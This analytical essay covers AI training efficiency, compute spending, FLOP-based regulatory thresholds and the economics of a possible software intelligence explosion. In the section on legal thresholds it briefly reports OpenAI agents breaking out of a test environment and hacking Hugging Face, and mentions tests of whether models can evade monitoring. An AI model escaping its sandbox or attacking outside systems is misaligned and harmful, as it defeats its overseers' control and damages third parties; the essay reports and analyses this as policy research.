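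That would be quite a coincidence if progress in pretraining and reasoning were independent, but the two compete for the same researchers and chips. A company that returns to pretraining after two years of concentrating on reasoning might well make slower progress on reasoning for a while. This explanation is still a hypothesis, and METR describes its notes as unfinished and less thoroughly reviewed than its reports. The explanation could be tested by giving all the models the same small number of output tokens. If it is right, scores under that restriction should start rising faster in 2026. Kaplan mentions a related OpenAI finding that models complete more tasks without written reasoning as their loss falls.

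### The missing compute figures

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomes OpenAI's data as evidence that pretraining still brings improvements, but asks for the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. Without that plot, readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from more compute and how much from better methods. If OpenAI's effective compute did grow 30-fold between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI could have used 30 times as much compute with unchanged methods, or three times as much with methods that were ten times as efficient. Software progress in pretraining would be zero in the first case and very fast in the second.

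A plot against compute would separate these cases if it also included small models trained with the old methods. The losses of those small models would show how much the loss falls with each tenfold increase in compute, which would replace the assumed values of E and a. Greater scale would explain GPT-6.2 Astra's lower loss if it lay on the line through the old models. If it lay below the line, the horizontal distance to the line would give the compute-equivalent gain. Outsiders would also need the number of training tokens and the share of code among them to tell better algorithms from better data.

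The one relevant fact Anthropic has disclosed is that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 1e26 FLOP to train. This upper limit doesn't show how much compute grew from one model to the next, so it can't be used to work out how much of the fall in Anthropic's loss came from efficiency.

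## How efficiency gains change compute budgets

Greater scale and better methods both raise effective compute, and their effects multiply:

growth in effective compute = growth in training compute × growth in efficiency

Suppose a developer's training compute grows fourfold a year, close to the historical trend for notable models, and its methods become three times as efficient each year. Effective compute then grows 12-fold a year, or 144-fold in two years.

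If training compute stays flat and methods keep improving efficiency threefold a year, effective compute grows ninefold in two years. But some of the efficiency gain may depend on growing compute. The results of Gundlach and colleagues imply that when compute grows fourfold a year, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year. If the threefold gain includes that factor, the yearly gain falls to 1.9-fold once compute stops growing.

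| Case | Compute after two years | Efficiency after two years | Effective compute after two years | Time to reach 144-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both grow | 16-fold | 9-fold | 144-fold | 2 years |
| Compute is flat | Unchanged | 9-fold | 9-fold | 4.5 years |
| Compute is flat and part of the gain depends on scale | Unchanged | 3.6-fold | 3.6-fold | 7.7 years |

The last case is probably too pessimistic, because developers today compare their methods with last year's, not with LSTMs. Davidson illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 1e25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3e25 FLOP in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 1e26 FLOP to match the newer model, so the gain looks 3.3-fold. If the company had used the 2026 methods with only 1e25 FLOP, the 2025 methods would have needed 2.5e25 FLOP to match the result, a 2.5-fold gain. Two years of 2.5-fold gains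 would raise effective compute about sixfold, compared with 11-fold for two years of 3.3-fold gains.

The two kinds of growth are partly linked, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. A developer whose whole compute budget stopped growing would probably find improvements more slowly. The flat cases therefore apply best to a developer that keeps its training runs the same size while continuing to expand its experiments.

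### Why cheaper training can cost more

Better methods lower the price of a model of a given quality. Whether developers then spend less in total depends on how much more they buy at the lower price. Economists call the extra use a rebound. In the classic example, William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's coal consumption because they made steam power worth using in more places.

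Suppose a 1% fall in the price of effective compute raises the amount that developers want by about ε%. If the price falls by a factor of g, spending changes by a factor of

g^(ε − 1)

If the price falls fourfold, spending halves when ε is 0.5, stays the same when ε is 1, and doubles when ε is 1.5.

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei argued that efficiency gains lead AI companies to spend more on their models. He was responding to claims that the Chinese company DeepSeek had made large budgets unnecessary. In his example, a $10 million model solves 40% of important coding tasks and a $100 million model solves 60%. An innovation that doubles efficiency would let a developer reach 40% for $5 million. The developer could keep the other $5 million, or spend the full $10 million and reach about 46%. Amodei thinks companies choose the better model and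 then raise their budgets further, because more intelligent systems are so valuable.

According to him, every leading company regularly finds such improvements. Most multiply efficiency by about 1.2, some by about 2, and a very few by about 10. He guessed that together they cut the cost of a given capability about fourfold a year. That figure appears to include cheaper hardware. Dividing it by the 1.5-fold yearly improvement in chips leaves about 2.7, which matches Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate for pretraining.

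His argument depends on extra capability being worth more than it costs. It would fail if customers were satisfied with existing models, or if companies could not raise the money for larger ones.

### What recent spending shows

So far, neither has happened. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You, Epoch AI, 2026). Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

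These increases came while the price of effective compute was falling quickly. If methods improved threefold a year and chips 1.5-fold, the price fell by a factor of 4.5 a year. For the lower price alone to explain the growth in spending, ε would have to be about 1.9 for Anthropic and 1.7 for OpenAI.

The true values are probably lower, because other factors also raised spending. The two companies' combined revenue tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. You and Bye (2026) calculate in *An update on AI's most important number* that it then rose from an annual rate of $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. Companies with that many new customers would have bought more chips even if their methods had not improved. But many of those customers came because the models had become better and cheaper, so efficiency gains also caused part of the revenue growth. The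 figures fit Amodei's account and are hard to reconcile with the idea that efficiency shrinks budgets, but they aren't enough to determine the size of the rebound.

Anthropic's spending also grew faster than its compute. The company spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or 58% of its revenue, up from 48% in the second quarter, according to 钛媒体's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026). About $5 billion of that went to short-term commitments, which cost much more than the same compute under multi-year contracts. These costs pushed the company back into an operating loss of $567 million, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Anthropic has still committed to about $895 billion of future spending, most of it for compute and infrastructure.

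Savings on labour can raise compute budgets as well. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI tools make researchers four times as productive and research compute stays the same, progress speeds up 2.1-fold. Each additional chip also contributes 2.1 times as much progress as before, because there are more good ideas to test on it. A company therefore has a reason to buy more chips, and if it quadruples its research compute, progress speeds up fourfold in total. These figures depend on assumed exponents, but the incentive exists whenever researchers and chips each make the other more useful.

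### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Total budgets can grow while individual training runs shrink. OpenAI had used about 100 times as much training compute for each whole-numbered generation of GPT as for the one before. GPT-5, released in August 2025, broke the pattern. It very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out earlier that year, but outperformed it on many useful tasks, including coding and search.

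Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains the decision with a rough calculation. Suppose GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. If reasoning techniques replace about nine tenths of the pretraining, a developer can reach the same performance with $20 million of pretraining and the same post-training, which cuts the total from $202 million to $22 million. OpenAI could then spend part of the saving on making the model better than GPT-4.5.

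OpenAI could in principle have applied the same techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. But reinforcement learning on a large model requires expensive rollouts, and OpenAI would have had to run many experiments at that size to learn what worked. It also needed more training tasks than it had. Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and people had been expecting a GPT-5 since late 2023, so OpenAI was under pressure to release a model soon. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI extended post-training on a smaller model as far as it could in the time available.

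GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5 in its final training run, but Epoch AI thinks its development probably took more once experiments are included. OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

Like OpenAI, other developers held back on training compute. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, although the compute used in the industry's largest runs was growing fivefold a year. Some of those large runs, such as the one for Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not produce models clearly better than their competitors.

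Epoch AI expected training runs to grow again with GPT-6. By one estimate, developers were increasing reinforcement learning compute tenfold every four months. At that pace, it would go from 1% of pretraining compute to matching it in eight months, and further increases would then be expensive. OpenAI was also about to receive many more chips. Epoch AI acknowledged that a shortage of text or reinforcement learning environments might still keep runs small.

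OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It scored 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 162, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI has not disclosed how much compute it used to train Astra, so the prediction remains unconfirmed.

OpenAI's loss curve allows a rough estimate of how much pretraining compute grew between GPT-4.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version of GPT-6. The fall in loss implies about 17 times as much effective compute if the curve has no floor and an exponent of 0.05, or about 39 times if it has a floor of 0.5 and an exponent of 0.10. If OpenAI's methods improved three- to sixfold a year for a year and a half, they account for a factor of 5 to 15, which leaves growth in actual compute of between almost nothing and a factor of about 7. Epoch AI was probably right that GPT-6 would use more compute than GPT-4.5, but the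 increase may be far smaller than the hundredfold steps of earlier generations.

### Claude models below 1e26 FLOP

Anthropic provided a second example on 4 December 2026, when co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that most of the Claude models released that year had been trained with less than 1e26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, and that some had used considerably less. He thinks outsiders had overestimated the figure. He concluded that much of the recent improvement came from better algorithms, and that compute is a poorer guide to the pace of progress than people expect (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026).

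*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on LessWrong, cites a clarification that the limit covers post-training as well as pretraining. Mohri and colleagues estimate that the largest pretraining runs used about 5e26 FLOP. Some of the strongest models of 2026 therefore took less than a fifth of the compute used in the largest earlier runs.

The word "most" allows for important exceptions. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 1e26 FLOP without contradicting the statement. Nesov suspects that the models below that threshold are mainly versions of Opus, and that one of them may have been trained partly using Mythos. In that case, the model's own training compute would not include the compute used for Mythos. Anthropic has not said which models are below the threshold or published a compute figure for any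 of them.

At $2 per chip-hour and 35% utilisation, a 1e26 FLOP training run on H100s costs about $160 million. That is under 2% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Most of that spending must have gone to serving customers, experiments, and perhaps a few much larger runs.

This complicates Amodei's argument that companies would put all their savings into training smarter models, and would soon train models that cost billions of dollars. Total spending has grown as he expected, but most models from his own company, Anthropic, cost far less than a billion dollars to train. According to a note reproduced by Willison (2025), Anthropic said in early 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet took less than 1e26 FLOP and a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that future models would be much bigger. At the prices above, $30 million buys about 2e25 FLOP,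 so a later model could use four times as much compute and still stay below 1e26 FLOP.

The larger runs may only be delayed. Anthropic has put off pretraining its next big model until January 2027, and Nesov expects the run to use about 1.5e27 FLOP. That figure is an outsider's guess, and Nesov's earlier guess was higher.

### Wider access and a higher frontier

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown distinguish two effects of an efficiency gain. More developers can afford a capability that already exists, and the developers who spend the most can reach capabilities that nobody had before.

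Suppose a capability requires 1e26 FLOP, and a small developer has 1e25 FLOP while a large one has 1e27. If methods become ten times as efficient for everyone, the small developer can reach the capability for the first time. The large developer now has the equivalent of 1e28 FLOP, which is still 100 times as much effective compute as the small one has.

If the gain grows with scale, the gap widens. Suppose the gain is tenfold at 1e25 FLOP and doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, as the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM roughly did. The small developer reaches the capability as before, but the large developer's gain is 40-fold, so its lead in effective compute grows from 100-fold to 400-fold. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has benefited developers with large compute resources more than smaller ones.

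Their conclusion concerns training from scratch. Followers can also learn from stronger models and copy published methods, which is one reason the compute needed to catch up has fallen faster than the compute needed at the frontier. DeepSeek is the best-known example. Amodei judged that DeepSeek-V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older, at a much lower cost, but argued that this fit the existing trend. If costs fall fourfold a year, and V3 being somewhat weaker accounts for another factor of two, it would cost about an eighth as much as the American models of a year earlier. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. A figure of $30 million to $50 million would be 5.7 to 9.4 times the $5.3 million that DeepSeek reported for pretraining.

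Amodei had an interest in playing down a competitor, and his essay defends American restrictions on chip exports to China. But the calculation uses DeepSeek's own price, and his estimate of how far behind V3 was seems to favor neither side.

The $5.3 million understates what a newcomer would need. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation. Amodei valued them at around $1 billion and put the total within a factor of two or three of what the large American companies had. DeepSeek used most of that capacity for research and other models. Catching up can therefore require a large company even when the final training run is cheap.

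Many organisations have enough chips to try to follow the leading developers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. But OpenAI and Anthropic are adding compute faster than the rest of the world, so the share available to followers may shrink.

### Legal thresholds in FLOP

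Several laws use training compute to decide which models are powerful enough to regulate. California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 1e26 operations in total (自由時報, *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法*, 2026). The law lets companies design their own safety practices but makes them disclose the evidence, and it gives government bodies the power to check. In *Trust but Verify*, a report on implementing the law, Ziosi (2026) notes that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. Ziosi treats the choice of which companies to cover as one of the main decisions California still has to make.

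Efficiency gains weaken a fixed threshold every year. Suppose a dangerous capability takes exactly 1e26 FLOP on the day a law comes into force.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Compute needed after two years (FLOP) | Time until 1e25 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.1e25 | 2.1 years |
| 6-fold | 2.8e24 | 1.3 years |
| 16-fold (Aaron Scher's median for catch-up) | 3.9e23 | 10 months |

McCandlish's statement suggests that this has already happened, since most of the year's Claude models fall below California's threshold of 1e26. Anthropic supported the bill and described 1e26 as a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 1e25 for models from large developers. IT之家 reports that McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. If it does, competitors' comparable models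 are more likely to be above 1e26 already, and the models newly covered would mainly be Claude models.

At the rates in the table, cutting the threshold tenfold keeps it up to date for between ten months and two years, but also covers more models of no special concern. A run of 1e25 FLOP costs about $16 million on the same assumptions as before, and an inefficient developer can spend that on an unremarkable model. Restricting the rule to large developers avoids burdening small companies, but it also exempts a small follower that reaches a dangerous capability cheaply.

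McCandlish thinks the compute threshold kept the rules from covering a serious incident in which OpenAI agents broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, California said the hack did not meet the law's threshold for reporting. A reporting threshold can depend on the harm an incident causes as well as on the model's size, so a lower FLOP limit alone might not have brought the hack under the law.

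Distillation and synthetic data make it harder to define a model's training compute. Epoch AI asks whether a small model's total should include the compute used to train a larger model that generated its data. If it doesn't, a developer could train one very large model, keep it for internal use, and release smaller ones that stay under a compute limit. If it does, a modest model could count as frontier because it was trained on text generated by a frontier model.

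Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Anthropic would rather rely on several measures: tests of what finished models can do, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and the extent to which AI develops new AI systems. Its proposal also includes independent evaluators who can see inside the companies. These tests don't go out of date when training becomes more efficient. But regulators can apply them only once a model exists, whereas a developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will take before it starts.

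International agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters face the same difficulty. backslashN discusses one proposal, Plan A, under which developers would publish their algorithmic advances, on the reasoning that this would be safe as long as inspectors monitored every cluster large enough to use them. If 1e26 FLOP is already enough for a frontier model, and published methods keep lowering that number, unmonitored clusters could become dangerous much sooner. Another commenter adds that a pause in development could not last as long as the plan assumes.

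Nesov thinks the result depends on which models are dangerous. If Fable 5 took 3e26 FLOP and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it still takes 1e26 FLOP. That would require about 50,000 H100s running at 35% utilisation for 67 days, which would be hard to hide. After a further tenfold gain, 10,000 H100s could match it in 33 days.

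## Whether AI-run research would make the gains compound

If AI systems did the research behind these efficiency gains, each gain could make the next one arrive sooner. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) examine whether this could become a runaway process, which they call a software intelligence explosion.

Suppose AI systems can do all of a company's AI research and the number of chips stays fixed. The systems find better algorithms. Some of these reduce the compute needed for inference, so the same chips can run more copies of the model to do research. Others make training more efficient, so the next models are more capable researchers. With more or better researchers, the company finds further improvements, and the cycle repeats.

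Improvements get harder to find over time, which works against compounding. Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives two examples of easy gains that developers have already used up: removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training text. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on whether AI-run research speeds up discovery more than this growing difficulty slows it.

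### The returns to research

Economists summarise the balance in one number, r. Each time the total research ever done doubles, efficiency grows by a factor of 2^r, so it doubles if r is 1 and quadruples if r is 2.

Suppose the AI researchers need 12 months to double the total. The next doubling takes twice as much work, but the same chips now do 2^r times as much research per month, so it takes

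12 × 2^(1 − r) months

The time per doubling changes by the same factor with each later doubling. The table shows how long each doubling takes and the total efficiency gain by its end.

| Doubling | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months, 1.6-fold | 12 months, 2-fold | 12 months, 2.8-fold |
| 2 | 15 months, 2.6-fold | 12 months, 4-fold | 8.5 months, 8-fold |
| 3 | 18 months, 4.3-fold | 12 months, 8-fold | 6 months, 23-fold |
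| 4 | 22 months, 7-fold | 12 months, 16-fold | 4.2 months, 64-fold |
| 5 | 28 months, 11-fold | 12 months, 32-fold | 3 months, 181-fold |

With r at 1.5, the intervals shrink so fast that infinitely many fit into 41 months. No real process can do that, so the formula must stop applying at some point, but progress could become very fast before then. With r at 0.7, efficiency still grows 11-fold, but this takes almost eight years and progress keeps slowing.

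If r is below 1, AI can still speed up research, but the speed-up doesn't sustain itself. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed is therefore compatible with an r above or below 1.

Researchers can estimate r from the period when people did the research. The usual model comes from the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = R^λ × A^(1 − β)

A is efficiency and R is the current research effort. λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. In this model r is λ/β. If efficiency grows at a steady rate, the two forces must cancel out, which gives

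r = (growth rate of efficiency) / (growth rate of research effort)

with both rates in logarithms.

### Estimates on both sides of 1

Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year (0.92 in natural logarithms) and research staff 2.4-fold (0.86). The ratio of the logarithms is 1.07, barely above the threshold. He bases the efficiency figure mainly on the threefold yearly fall in inference costs that Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues attributed to algorithms, because cheaper inference makes it possible to run more AI researchers.

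He also compares this result with earlier ones.

| Evidence | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| AI efficiency and staff growth (Tadepalli's estimate) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer vision, earlier estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision, later estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Several kinds of software | Not given | 1–4 |

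Ho and Whitfill (2025) give the estimate for language models and the later one for computer vision in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, and are openly sceptical of their own data. They measured research effort by counting published papers in each field, but language models also benefit from research in other fields. For example, residual connections, which carry information past a layer, owe much to work on computer vision. Counting academic research more fully would probably raise r, because staff and computing have grown more slowly in academia than at AI companies.

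When Ho and Whitfill instead measured research effort by OpenAI's staff and compute, their figures implied an r just under 1, about half the estimate from paper counts. That calculation assumes efficiency grows threefold a year. With Ho's later guess of tenfold, r would be about 2.

A single value of r also doesn't distinguish between making AI researchers cheaper and enabling them to do more kinds of work. If people still have to do a tenth of the research, and every task is needed in a fixed proportion, even unlimited AI labour can speed up research at most tenfold. In Tadepalli's account, an explosion therefore requires both that AI become more efficient at tasks it can already do and that the share of tasks only people can do shrink fast enough.

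To measure how fast that share shrinks, he used METR's time horizon and the lengths of the tasks in METR's tests. If research tasks have a similar spread of lengths, each doubling of the time horizon would automate about 60% of the remaining human work. He estimated the return on this side at 3.45, well above the threshold of 1, though the 95% interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22.

Both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. He does not treat this as the probability of an explosion, because the simulations only combine uncertain historical estimates. The result depends most on how fast efficiency improves. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

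*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* approaches the question using the Epoch Capabilities Index. In Epoch AI's data, multiplying training compute by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points to the index. If better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency also adds about 6.5 points. To sustain an acceleration, each point must raise research productivity by roughly 15%, so that the 6.5 points together are enough to produce the next gain of the same size.

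Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Spread over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point. This is below the 15% threshold, even though the staff probably overestimated the benefit. But that threshold is based on efficiency and research effort both growing threefold a year. If efficiency grew tenfold instead, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and 9% would be enough. The calculation can't rule out an explosion while estimates of efficiency growth differ this much.

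### More researchers with the same chips

AI systems that do research need chips for their experiments as well as to run on. A company with a fixed supply of chips could run a million of these systems and still have too few left to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily research labour can replace the compute used in experiments.

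If labour can easily replace compute, the usual threshold of r = 1 applies. If the two are needed together, extra AI researchers eventually add nothing. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as algorithms improve. In that case, even a constant number of human researchers could produce one, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

There is also an intermediate case, in which extra labour always helps but by less than it would with more chips. The condition becomes

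(1 − compute's share of research spending) × r > 1

Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute accounts for about two thirds of research spending. If so, r must be above 3 for the gains to compound, and none of the central estimates in the table is that high. Even the r of about 2 implied by tenfold yearly efficiency gains would shrink to about 0.7 after adjusting for compute's share.

To find out which case applies, Whitfill and Wu used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek covering 2014 to 2024 to examine how the companies' mix of labour and compute changed with the price of each. The elasticity of substitution measures how strongly the mix responds. If it is above 1, labour and compute can replace each other fairly easily, while a value below 1 means that a shortage of either holds back progress.

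The first estimate was 2.58. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, so companies bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose, as expected if chips can replace researchers.

But the experiments that matter may have to grow along with the largest models. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the analysis, replacing a company's total research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it could run. These experiments became more expensive relative to wages, yet companies still spent a growing share of their money on them. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without more experiments.

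The data are too weak to show which of these results is right. There are only 27 observations, and the companies' research compute was unknown, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, although the second estimate is supposed to measure how companies chose that number. The ratio also looks wrong. Epoch AI later estimated that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, so experiments used far more compute than training did.

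Better researchers could get more from the same chips by choosing experiments more carefully or learning more from small ones. There is some reason to doubt that this would be enough. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports, based on a literature review and small-scale tests, that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Reasoning training, for example, would probably have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2. But this evidence is about human researchers, and AI researchers might be better at predicting which ideas will work at scale.

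### Work that has to happen in order

Some research can't go faster however many researchers and chips are available. Suppose a project needs ten experiments, each of which takes three days and depends on the result of the one before. The project will take at least 30 days whether ten AI researchers work on it or ten million. More chips would allow other projects to run at the same time, but wouldn't shorten this one.

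Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that the usual models ignore these constraints. They allow for some duplicated work but still assume that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. In Trammell's model, progress depends on whichever is scarcer, research effort or the ability to divide that effort among many workers and combine the results. Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of agents is one tool that increases this ability.

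An r above 1 is then necessary for an explosion but no longer sufficient. If the ability to divide work grows as fast as the AI workforce, the limit never matters. If it grows somewhat more slowly, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it grows more slowly still, automating research may raise the rate of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

AI systems that do research should be easier to coordinate than human researchers. New copies start with everything the others know, and they can share code and experiment logs without months of training. Trammell expects this to allow a large one-time jump in the number of researchers who can usefully work together. AI researchers also won't leave to found competitors, and smarter ones may need fewer experiments. But copies of one model tend to have the same blind spots, so a thousand of them may propose much the same experiment.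 Developers could train them to think more differently.

The progress of agents working on the NanoGPT speedrun levelled off after at most a few thousand dollars of spending. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats this as evidence that extra AI labour currently adds little. The evidence is early and covers only one task, and the agents may have been held back by a lack of good ideas rather than poor coordination. Still, running more AI researchers can cause an explosion only if the extra ones are useful.

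AI may also improve some parts of development much faster than others. The same paper predicts that this will cause "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up and then stalls on the parts AI has not improved.

### Gains that need growing training runs

If chips are fixed, training runs also stop growing. This affects r because some of the measured efficiency gains came from using old inventions at a larger scale. Anyone who credits these gains entirely to research will overestimate r.

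Davidson thinks the error is small if a company compares new methods with recent ones. In his example from the previous section, the yearly gain falls from 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold when the company tests the new methods with last year's compute, which is the right comparison when compute isn't growing. He suspects that rumours of tenfold yearly gains inside AI companies come from comparisons over such short intervals, so the tenfold figure would need only a modest correction.

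Even a modest correction can matter when r is close to 1. On a logarithmic scale, going from 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold reduces r by about a quarter, which would lower an estimate of 1.2 to 0.9 and one of 1.89 to 1.4. Davidson's numbers are only illustrations, and the true correction could be larger or smaller.

Published estimates of r rely on many years of data, so they probably need a larger correction than companies' own figures would. In Forethought's comparison for 2017 to 2025, efficiency improved about half as fast with a fixed compute budget as with a growing one. Halving the estimate of 1.89 for language models would bring it to just under 1.

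Anson Ho of Epoch AI gives the problem more weight than Davidson does. He argues that existing models credit research effort with gains that came from larger training runs. Progress with fixed compute would require many improvements that work well at the current scale, or a few that work extremely well. Ho thinks both are hard to find, since otherwise researchers would have found them already. He leans towards expecting strong compute bottlenecks, but still gives a probability of about 15% to software becoming 100,000 times as efficient within a year.

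One reply is that researchers have had little reason to look for such improvements. Companies expected their training runs to keep growing, so they developed methods for larger runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that if compute stopped growing, researchers would turn to methods that make better use of small runs, as some academic labs already do. A determined effort could then achieve more than past gains at a fixed scale would suggest.

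Forethought also suggests that scale dependence might make an explosion more likely, because each increase in compute may open up a new set of useful algorithms. If an explosion began after training runs had reached 1e32 FLOP, there might be far more to discover than if it began at 1e27. But this also means that past rates are weak evidence about whether researchers would find more or less at the new scale.

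Davidson is probably right that careful short-term comparisons remove most of the bias in r. But this doesn't answer Ho's broader concern, because finding the improvements may itself take growing amounts of compute. AI researchers with small experiment budgets may never notice an idea that helps only in large runs. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) also raises this difficulty.

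All of these arguments assume a fixed supply of chips, which helps isolate the effect of software but isn't a forecast. More capable models bring in revenue, which companies use to buy more chips. This slower feedback loop could keep progress accelerating even if software alone could not.

### Measurements that would separate the positions

Ho and Whitfill argue that more statistical analysis of the same historical data will add little, and that experiments would be more useful. To test whether compute is a bottleneck, a company could randomly give some research teams more chips than others and compare how much they improve a model. If compute accounts for two thirds of research effort, halving a team's chips should cut its effective effort by about 37%, while halving its staff should cut it by about 21%. Giving teams extra AI researchers but no extra chips would be a more direct test. Those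 teams should keep improving the model if labour can replace compute, and get stuck if it can't.

Randomising the work of highly paid staff would be expensive, so *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests using AI agents as the research teams, or asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Managers' answers would be guesses, but they could show whether people inside the companies think compute or researchers are scarcer.

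Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as speeding up NanoGPT, and a fixed amount of time. The point at which extra agents mostly repeat one another's work would show how many the task can use. Repeating the test with better coordination software would show how quickly that limit rises. The fixed deadline helps separate the effect of adding agents from the effect of ideas running out over time.

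Ho and Whitfill suggest testing for scale dependence by checking how well methods found in small training runs work in large ones. If most of them carry over, AI researchers could make progress with little compute. They also suggest measuring how much software progress comes from data, using experiments that control both the algorithms and the text. They think an explosion would be less likely if data accounts for a large share. Ho has since become less sure of this, because AI systems might be able to build better reinforcement learning environments without larger training runs. Davidson also doubts that data would stop an explosion.

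A reader of Ho and Whitfill's article questioned the whole approach and thought it would be better to study what prevents AI from doing the necessary research tasks, such as its difficulty with learning continuously or from few examples. The two approaches are compatible, because a high r has little effect if essential research still needs people, and full automation doesn't produce an explosion if r is too low.

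The rate of efficiency growth may be the most useful number to know. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing it exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. AI companies could measure it by testing new methods with last year's compute, as Davidson describes. Outsiders can run such tests only on small models, but the relevant scale is that of the companies' best models.
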